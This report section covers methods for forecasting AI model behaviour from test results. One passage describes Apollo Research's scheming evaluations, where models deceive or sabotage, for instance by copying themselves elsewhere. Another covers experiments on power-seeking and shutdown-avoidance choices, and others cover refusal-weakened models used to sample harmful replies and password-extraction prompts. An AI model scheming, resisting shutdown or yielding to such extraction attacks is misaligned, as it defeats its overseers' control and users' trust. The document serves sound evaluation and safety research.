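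Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded protections that also restrict some biology research with both good and harmful uses, so the model's safeguards did not depend wholly on the negative finding. The negative judgement matters more for the smaller models. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 narrower safeguards because it estimates that they are well below Opus 5.5 in this area. It tested Haiku 5.5 only with automated tests, without human experts or participants. On one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. A ranking by general ability can therefore be wrong about a particular skill, and Anthropic relies on that ranking to choose safeguards for the smaller models.

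## Studies that predict test results from other test results

When Anthropic chose safeguards for its smaller models based on their general ability, it was in effect predicting some test results from others. This is the easiest kind of prediction. A developer can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, so outcomes are plentiful. The results used to train the predictor are marked in the same way as the results it forecasts, and there are no users whose habits could change. A method that fails at it is unlikely to do better at predicting behaviour in use.

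### Training an assessor

An *assessor* is a predictor that learns from past test results to forecast whether a model will succeed on a given task. To train one, researchers run the model on a large set of questions, describe each question $i$ by a list of numbers $x_i$, and record whether the answer was right ($v_i = 1$) or wrong ($v_i = 0$). They then fit a function $a(x)$ that estimates the probability of success from a question's description, and check it on questions that they held back. Unlike a grader, which needs the model's reply, this kind of assessor uses only the question, so it can forecast success before the model runs.

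*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows why such forecasts can be more useful than an average score. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%, of which only some are predictable. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so passengers could learn which trips to avoid. Two others fail in patterns that involve both factors, and the last two have no simple pattern.

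Researchers judge assessors on ranking and *calibration*. The AUC, also used in the conflict study, measures how well an assessor ranks questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. Calibration is how closely the forecasts match the model's actual success rates. For example, the model should get about 70% of the questions with a 70% forecast right. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups forecasts into bands and averages the gaps between each band's average forecast and actual success rate. Good calibration alone is not enough, because an assessor can be well calibrated without being able to tell easy questions from hard ones. If a model answers 71% of questions correctly, a forecast of 71% for every question is perfectly calibrated on that test but has an AUC of 0.5.

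### Predicting success from a task's demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates what each question demands of whoever answers it on 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales concern abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is, because a model may have memorised a common question, and how much work it involves, because ten easy sums in one question give ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

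GPT-4o assigned the levels from written rubrics, with three example questions for each level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of questions, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's levels and the levels five people agreed on ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

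The scales also give a measure of ability. For one scale at a time, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level $d$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s(d - a)}}$$

Here $s$ is the steepness of the curve and $a$ is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on natural-science knowledge and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. In the weighted sum for incidence, the repetition would change the shares $p_k$ but not the failure rates $f_k$, so an ability estimate can remain valid when a change in the mix of questions makes an average score useless.

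Comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demand profile can predict whether the model will succeed. With four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the second demand is well above the second ability. For their main results, though, Zhou and colleagues train a *random forest*, which averages the answers of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Each candidate model has its own forest, which takes about four seconds to train and uses the 19 numbers for a question to calculate the model's probability of success.

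They compare it with two assessors that use the question's wording. One is a random forest that uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text, from GloVe, an older system. The other is LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained further to predict success from the question. This training takes 300 hours on a graphics processor for each candidate model.

The data are 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with answers from 15 models. The weakest model, Babbage-002, got 10% right and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on held-out questions from tasks in the training data, then on whole tasks and benchmarks excluded from it. Each cell below gives the AUC followed by the calibration error, averaged over the 15 models with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

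| Questions to predict | Demand levels | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

These figures are from the 2025 preprint. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

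On familiar tasks, the demand levels rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model does, though they give more accurate probabilities. They rank questions better than the fine-tuned model as the questions become less familiar. The embeddings do worst on new benchmarks, where their AUC is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Withholding those benchmarks from the training data may contribute to this, if the AUC pools questions from different benchmarks. Removing a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the remaining data, so an assessor that has learned little beyond this average will overestimate the model's success on the hard benchmark.

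An average AUC of 0.747 means that the assessor still puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The AUC also falls more for some kinds of model than for others. For GPT-4o, the AUC of the demand-based assessor falls from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, a *reasoning model* that works through intermediate steps before it answers, it falls from 0.853 to 0.710. The other reasoning models, which are the more recent kind, show similar losses.

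Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker forecasts for new benchmarks to gaps in the data. Their twenty benchmarks leave out many combinations of demands, and few of the questions are too hard for the best models. They expect that with better coverage, forecasts for new benchmarks would be as good as those for familiar ones. This hypothesis is fairly easy to test, and if it holds, the relation between demands and success is stable and only the data are lacking. That relation would still cover only correct answers to written questions. It would not cover propensities, such as whether a model tends to deceive or to give forbidden help, for which they suggest that other researchers add new scales.

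### From one benchmark to another

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tried simpler assessors on more models and got much weaker results. They collected 41 models' answers to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and trained assessors on part of the data. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning text into numbers with one of three classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. For unfamiliar data, they used 5,761 difficult reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), on which they had results for 38 of the models.

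Even on held-back MMLU-Pro questions, most pairs did only slightly better or worse than chance, and the best had an AUC near 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues found worse results on BBH, especially in calibration. The best pairs on BBH also differed from the best on MMLU-Pro, so a developer who picks an assessor by its record on familiar questions may pick the wrong one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how far an assessor can make a fallible model dependable. Suppose a user will accept errors on at most 10% of the questions the model answers. The assessor rejects the questions with the lowest forecasts of success until the rest meet that limit, and the score is the share of questions left. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor scored well, which is unsurprising because the best model gets 75% right unaided. The share dropped sharply at 10%, and for limits stricter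 than 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. They note that very low limits are the ones that matter for catastrophic risks.

The assessor for GPT-4o most overestimated the model's chance of success on short questions, many of which look straightforward, and most underestimated it on very long ones, often about law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the assessor's estimates were reasonable and attribute the errors to GPT-4o. That explanation is of little help to a developer who needs the forecast, because an assessor is supposed to predict when a model will fail on questions that look easy.

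The two studies' results on *familiar* data probably differ partly because of the range of questions. Zhou and colleagues mixed 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so an assessor can raise its score by ranking questions from an easy benchmark above questions from a hard one. There is less room to do this with MMLU-Pro alone. The conflict forecasts of Blattman and colleagues similarly looked better than they were because some districts are violent every year. Better text features can't explain the gap, since GloVe is cruder than the best embeddings in PredictaBoard and still reached 0.805 on the mixed questions. PredictaBoard also includes many weak models, and when a model mostly guesses, which questions it gets right is largely random. Only the more accurate models had assessors with a high AUC.

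### Filling in missing benchmark scores

Developers often want to know a model's score on a whole benchmark rather than its answer to one question. Whole-benchmark scores are easier to predict because much of the randomness in single answers averages out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, try to predict these scores from a model's results on other benchmarks. They gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 2,604 of the 11,172 cells in their table, and built a method called BenchPress to predict the missing scores.

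BenchPress first converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90% to 93.1% counts as much as one from 50% to 60%. After putting all benchmarks on a common scale, it predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_m + \bar{x}_b - \bar{x} + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\bar{x}_m$, $\bar{x}_b$ and $\bar{x}$ are the averages for the model, the benchmark and the whole table. These give a first guess from the general level of each. The last two terms adjust the guess for models that are unusually good or bad at a certain type of benchmark. Each model has two numbers $u$ and each benchmark two numbers $v$. The method holds the $v$s fixed while it finds the $u$s that best fit the known scores, then holds the $u$s fixed and finds the $v$s, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values stops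 it from reading too much into a few scores.

When only one of a new model's scores is known, the estimates of its general level and both of its $u$s depend on that score alone, so the prediction stays close to what is typical. Each further score helps to separate general strength from strength in a particular area. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the error drops sharply over the first few known scores. Their results for larger sets of known scores follow, in percentage points for nearly all benchmarks.

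| Known scores | Median error |
|---|---|
| A random half of each model's public scores | 4.6 |
| Up to five benchmarks, chosen for accuracy | 3.93 |
| Up to five benchmarks, chosen from a cheaper list | 4.55 |
| Five scores of a newly released model, with all other data from before its release | 4.83 |

The last row most closely matches a developer's position before a release. It covers 27 models, and its error is not much larger than in the other rows. The rows are not strictly comparable, however, because they differ in their models and known scores. Relations between benchmarks seem to have stayed fairly stable from one generation of models to the next.

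An error of four or five points is also close to the noise in the scores. Running the same test twice can change a score by one to three points, and running it with different software can change it by more than five. But these errors are medians, so half the predictions miss by more, and a few miss by a lot. In one of OpenAI's Critical biology tests, Astra fell about seven points short of the threshold. A predicted score with this sort of error would not have established whether Astra was above or below the threshold. BenchPress gives a 90% interval for each prediction, which a developer could use to decide which tests it must still run.

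Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the table behaves as if two factors determine a model's scores. Their better evidence is that predictions of hidden scores are most accurate with two factors and get worse with more. They also show that two factors account for over 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no gaps, but those blocks are small. In one, with 13 benchmarks and only six models, two factors account for 95.9% of the variation. This is less striking than it sounds, because five factors are enough to account for all the differences among any six models. Accurate prediction with two factors also doesn't mean that models have only two abilities. Three quarters of the table's cells are empty, so it may hold too little data to estimate a third factor.

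The stronger factor is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The other separates types of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other. Having only two factors is compatible with the 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues, because questions can make many different demands even if models differ mostly in overall strength. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their dimensions predict almost as well as the full set.

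BenchPress relies on general capability, which limits its use for dangerous-capability evaluations. It is weakest when a model's result departs from its general capability, as with Haiku 5.5's strong result on RNA sequences. A benchmark labelled simply "Safety" is among the five in the table that follow general capability least. BenchPress also needs other models' scores on a benchmark to predict a new model's score, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with at least eight scores. A dangerous-capability test that a developer has just written has no scores yet. An assessor based on demand levels could in principle forecast results on such a test, because it needs only the questions and the candidate model's results on other tests.

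Finally, the accuracy figures are based only on published scores. Developers can leave out benchmarks on which their models did badly, so the errors could be larger for scores that were never published than for the published scores hidden in these experiments. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that scores are not missing at random. They also don't claim that a predictable benchmark is unnecessary, because running it can still show where a model fails.

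### Precursor tests for scheming

Ordinary benchmark results are easy to predict from one another partly because stronger models do better on nearly all benchmarks. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) looks at tests of scheming, where this is much less true. *Scheming* means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. In May 2024 Apollo Research wrote tests of two skills it expected a scheming model to need. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself, and it later checked whether results on the first set would have predicted results on the second.

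One precursor skill is reasoning about oneself. In a typical task, the model must send an email containing a word that a filter garbles, so it has to notice the problem and edit the filter's list. The other skill is keeping track of what someone else knows. For example, a model might have to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without letting the user learn the baby's sex from the doctor's emails. In the scheming tests, the model is given a goal and then discovers that its developers or users want something else. The tests check whether it resorts to deception or sabotage, for instance by copying itself to another computer.

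Every test has an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differ in how many hints the model gets. Apollo Research ran each one 100 times on each of 22 models. It then looked for pairs of thresholds that could serve as an alarm, such that a model scoring below, say, 0.3 on the precursor tests would never score above 0.1 on scheming. It tried a ten-by-ten grid of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs missed few scheming models, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model reached it. Many of the more useful pairs missed scheming models. Straight-line predictions of the scheming scores from the precursor scores were also poor.

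Apollo Research rates the precursor tasks' power to predict scheming as low to medium, depending on the analysis. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo blames the design of the hard tasks, which usually require a single odd insight. Without a hint, a model has to suspect that something is altering its output, and even very capable models often don't check, so they score zero. If most models score zero, the test can't distinguish those that will later scheme from those that won't. On the hard versions, models also generally didn't score higher on the precursor tasks than on the scheming tests, so a warning based on the precursor tasks could have come too late.

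The scheming tests are also hard to predict, because they mix capability with propensity. Consistent with this, general ability correlated at 0.816 with the precursor scores across models, but at only 0.412 with the scheming scores. Squaring these correlations shows that general ability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores and a sixth of the variation in scheming scores. A method like BenchPress would therefore have little information for predicting the scheming scores.

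The most important limitation is the small number of models, because each supplies only one case of how precursor scores relate to scheming scores. If the calculation included all 22 models, the correlation of 0.412 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.71. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, which makes the effective sample even smaller. A hundred runs are enough to estimate one model's success rate to within about 10 percentage points either way. With a hundred pairs of thresholds to choose from, however, some will look reliable by luck. Apollo Research presents the work as a research note and warns against broad conclusions.

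These results bear on two of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list, that tests for precursors measure them and that a dangerous capability can't arise without them. If a model schemes after failing the precursor tests, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the scores don't show which. The problems with the hard versions suggest that the tests didn't measure the precursors properly. In that case, scheming may well require reasoning about oneself, but the developer would still have had no reliable warning.

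Apollo Research recommends testing directly for the capability of interest wherever possible. That is sensible for a model that already exists, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be dangerous. Apollo Research also says its analysis benefited from hindsight. Nobody could have known in 2024 that the easy versions would be the ones worth watching.

### Scoring developers on their forecasts

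All of these studies score a statistical method, but Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, suggests scoring developers on how well they predict their own models' behaviour. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* calls this a *prediction evaluation* and sketches how a regulator with the power to license models might run one. The developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator writes new tests of the same general type but with more varied inputs, describes them to the developer, and asks it to predict, without running them, whether the model will succeed at each. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing, impose closer monitoring or block the release.

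When one outcome is much more common than the other, a developer can be right most of the time by always predicting it, so the scoring needs care. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Another option is Winkler's score, which Pacchiardi and colleagues use for assessors. It scores probability forecasts, giving 0 for always forecasting the average success rate and 1 for perfect forecasts.

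Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalises only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind the forecasts, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

The proposal rests on the inference that a developer who can't predict how its model will do on new tests probably can't predict how it will behave in the real world either. This is plausible because deployment usually brings a wider range of conditions than any test, so predicting real-world behaviour requires extrapolating further than predicting the results of another test.

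Behaviour in deployment can be easier to predict than test results. A developer might forecast the overall rate of some misbehaviour in ordinary traffic, as OpenAI has tried to do, even if it is poor at predicting the outcomes of individual, deliberately unusual tasks, just as an insurer can forecast the number of accidents next year without knowing which drivers will have them. Failure to predict test results is therefore stronger evidence against a prediction method when the tests resemble the intended use and involve the same kind of forecast.

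The converse inference, from good forecasts of tests to good forecasts of deployment, is much weaker. Chan notes that predicting behaviour in use requires knowing both the conditions a model will meet and how it will behave in them, and his proposal deals only with the second. A developer could know every failure rate $f_k$ in the weighted sum exactly and still get the incidence wrong because users send a different mix of requests than the developer expected. In a prediction evaluation, the regulator chooses the mix and the developer gets a description of it in advance, but nobody can give the developer such a description of the requests that users will send next month.

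Invented numbers illustrate how failing a prediction evaluation can be more informative than passing one. Suppose that 40% of developers can predict deployment well, and that 90% of these would pass. Suppose that half of the other developers would pass too, because the new tests are fairly similar to the old ones. A developer who fails then has only a 12% chance of being able to predict deployment well, down from 40%. For one who passes, the chance rises only to 55%. Chan likewise treats a good score only as evidence of understanding, not as proof of safety. A regulator could make a pass more informative by choosing tests that are less similar to those the developer has already run. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that this would make a difference, as even their best assessor was less accurate on new benchmarks than on new tasks.

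Chan raises two doubts about whether the exercise is worthwhile. First, a developer who is unsure how far its results generalise could run more tests instead. If they all came out well, it might be justified in trusting the model even if some details had surprised it. Second, if everyone is bad at these forecasts, the scores won't separate careful developers from careless ones. The second doubt has some support. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a challenge set by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only marginally better than random guessing at predicting GPT-4's successes. A developer could use an assessor instead of its staff's intuition, but its forecasts would then probably be better on familiar kinds of question than on new ones.

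Prediction evaluations also reveal little about failures too rare to appear in a few hundred new tests. If a failure never appears, a developer who predicts success every time gets a perfect score, whether or not they know the failure exists.

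## Extrapolating from small test sets to rare failures

A clean test result puts a limit on how common a failure can be, but often a loose one. By the same calculation as for ten releases without a catastrophe, the highest failure rate per conversation that is still compatible with $n$ clean, independent conversations at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After a million conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that would be 3,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Such a failure is also far rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI gives as the practical limit of its method.

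The formula requires independent conversations. A tester who sends each of 1,000 queries 1,000 times gets a million replies but learns nothing directly about any other query. A failure can be rare because few users send the query that triggers it, or because a common query triggers it only once in many thousands of replies. Testers who take one reply per query can't tell these cases apart.

### Elicitation probabilities

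In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, propose a way to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply sampled from the model for that query shows a given behaviour. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will both look safe after a single reply, but measuring the probabilities shows that the first is much more likely to produce the behaviour.

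Suppose a deployment consists of $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The *worst-query risk* is the largest of them, which corresponds to the most effective jailbreak anyone will try. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, so it counts only queries that trigger the behaviour routinely. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model replies once to each query:

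$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Aggregate risk can be high even if no query is dangerous by itself. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases like this in their data. In this report, the incidence of the behaviour is the average of the per-query probabilities $p_i$.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

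Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It first converts each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores never implies a probability above 1. Next, the method ranks the test queries by score. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of queries and the tenth highest marks the top 1%. With $S(\psi)$ as the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the method fits a line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

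$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The forecast for the worst of $n$ queries is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi(n) = -(\ln n + b)/a$, converted back into a probability.

A straight line in these units means the negative logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the lowest probability among the top 1% of test queries is 0.000001, and among the top 0.1% it is 0.0001. The negative logarithm (to base 10) falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

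| Share of queries | Negative logarithm | Lowest probability in the group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6 | 0.000001 | Test |
| Top 0.1% | 4 | 0.0001 | Test |
| Top 0.01% | 2.67 | 0.0022 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| Top 0.0001% | 1.19 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The forecast worst-query risk for a deployment of 100,000 queries is therefore about 0.017, although the worst query in the test had a probability of 0.0001. Reading the line in the other direction gives the behaviour frequency, with about one query in 2.6 million triggering the behaviour at least 10% of the time. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by randomly drawing common probabilities from the test data and rare ones from the line.

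Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives the reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel family, has a tail that is nearly straight in these units. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power increases. The analogy only motivates this assumption, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

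### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They then repeatedly split the queries into a small test set and a much larger set representing deployment. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to *all* the test scores, so ordinary queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. This baseline assumes that $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability, follows a log-normal distribution.

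A second set of experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for misaligned choices. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model to set it up for a particular job). The table gives errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
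|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 (50 times) | 2.4 (250 times) |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.80 (6 times) | 3.66 (4,500 times) |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 (20 times) | 2.5 (300 times) |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1 times) | 0.12 (1.3 times) |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 (11 times) | 4.10 (12,500 times) |

The worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses concern tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error in probability was below 0.02. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a million makes little difference for a single reply, but it matters if a billion people send similar queries.

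The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. This is an advantage because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Larger test sets also helped. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But a pool of 100,000 queries allows only one split of that size, so each combination of topic and model provides just one case.

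The results look best for misaligned choices. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights an average absolute error of 0.05 for the worst query, against 0.12 for the baseline. But that average includes questions for which the test set already contained a system prompt that made the model choose the misaligned answer more than half the time. A developer needs the forecast most when the test set contains no such prompt, and in those cases the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues scored groups of ten questions together, the two methods did about equally well.

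These results are from models released in 2024. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, to deployments small enough to simulate. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment of a billion would span six orders of magnitude. They expect the line to extend that far, but checking that against known outcomes would be too expensive.

### Stand-ins for harm

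Most of the misuse figures give the probability that the model produces one fixed sentence or a key term within it. Researchers can calculate this from the model's internal probabilities in a single pass, without sampling. A correct answer in different words doesn't count, so the fixed-sentence figure understates how often the model gives useful help. The key-term version gives higher probabilities, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply.

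Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment closer to real misuse. They sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries per topic and checked whether the key term appeared anywhere. The forecast's average absolute error for the worst query was 0.17 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.29. When only the deployment set contained a query that produced the key term more than half the time, the forecast gave advance warning in 75% of cases.

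The method therefore still works when the target is somewhat broader, though it missed a quarter of the cases that mattered most. Even the broader target is only a word in a reply, and the presence of that word does not establish that the instructions are complete or that a person could follow them. In the earlier equation for expected attacks, the forecast is evidence about how often the model gives help, but not about how many people will try or how much the help improves their chances.

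### Measuring the probabilities with fewer samples

A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million needs about a million replies to produce one failure, so repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure such probabilities with less compute and without relying on a fixed sentence.

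They first showed that testing a single reply to each request can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five models whose weights are public. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most probable reply. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed, as Llama-3.1-8B harmfully answered fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but harmfully answered more after about 1,000 samples per request.

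Their solution is *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for having done so. To make the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusal, and weaken it. If the unsafe version produces replies $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the estimated elicitation probability is

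$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)} \, h(y_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 if a grader judges the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives harmful replies with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version with probability 0.2. If every harmful reply becomes more likely by the same factor, each one counts as 0.0005 of a failure. Among 500 samples there will be about 100 harmful replies, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no failure at all.

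In practice the factor varies from reply to reply. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few replies get enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues search for the steering strength that keeps this variation small. They can also blend the two models or switch to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities near one in 10,000.

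This method measures the risk of a query the tester already has. It doesn't replace the fitted line of Jones and colleagues, which concerns queries nobody has written yet. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction between direct probability estimation and forecasting. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two by using their own estimates, instead of the fixed sentences, as the input to the line.

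They also tested their own forecast on 309 of the requests, each reworded 25 times by another model. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easy test because a random split puts versions of the same request on both sides. The forecast also uses only the distribution observed in the test, with no fitted tail, so it assigns zero probability to any later query exceeding the highest risk already measured.

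Rewording requests in ordinary ways, with no attempt at a jailbreak, changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A test set with only one wording per request can therefore miss the wordings most likely to produce harmful replies.

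The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outside testers don't. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't reason before answering, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or agents. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) covers models that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts, and estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. A tester might find the severity that a tenth of prompts exceed, explore prompts above that level, find the severity that a tenth of those exceed, and so on. Five such steps reach the severity that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds.

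With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues induced severe cases of wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long replies, and estimated their probability. Their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they built their prompts from tokens (words and word fragments) chosen by a random procedure, not from text written by users. They say the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

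### When the line is wrong

Anthropic compares its method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and extrapolating to deeper water. In summer, many lakes have a warm layer above a much colder one, and the temperature drops sharply between them. Someone who measured only the upper layer would find a regular pattern and still predict the wrong temperature for the deep water.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, set out the two assumptions that correspond to this problem. The tail must stay straight all the way to the size of the deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of query that will score highest in use. They checked the worst-query forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, taken from the WildChat collection of conversations. The risk was that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too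 low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

The errors don't always go in that direction. When Schwarzer and Niekum extrapolated from 5,000 WildChat conversations to 50,000, using five other ways of scoring them, the forecast was too high on average for four of the five. For one of those four, a measure of offensive openings similar to the first, the forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts and too high from 5,000 or 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the usual way of assigning ranks to the ten highest scores tends to push the forecast up, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. A developer therefore can't treat the tendency to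 overestimate as a safety margin.

The more dangerous error occurs when the test lacks a kind of query that appears in deployment. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model never to reveal a password, then gave it prompts that tried to extract the password. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to such a test described only the weaker attacks. When the researchers drew the test from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

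They also prove that a test set can closely resemble real traffic overall and still have a completely different tail. Suppose two in every million real queries are of a new and much riskier type. Standard measures of the difference between the test and real distributions would be close to zero, as would the distance $d$ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Yet a deployment of a million queries would contain about two of the new type, and these would determine the worst-query risk. Showing that test queries resemble real ones on average is therefore not enough to justify the forecast.

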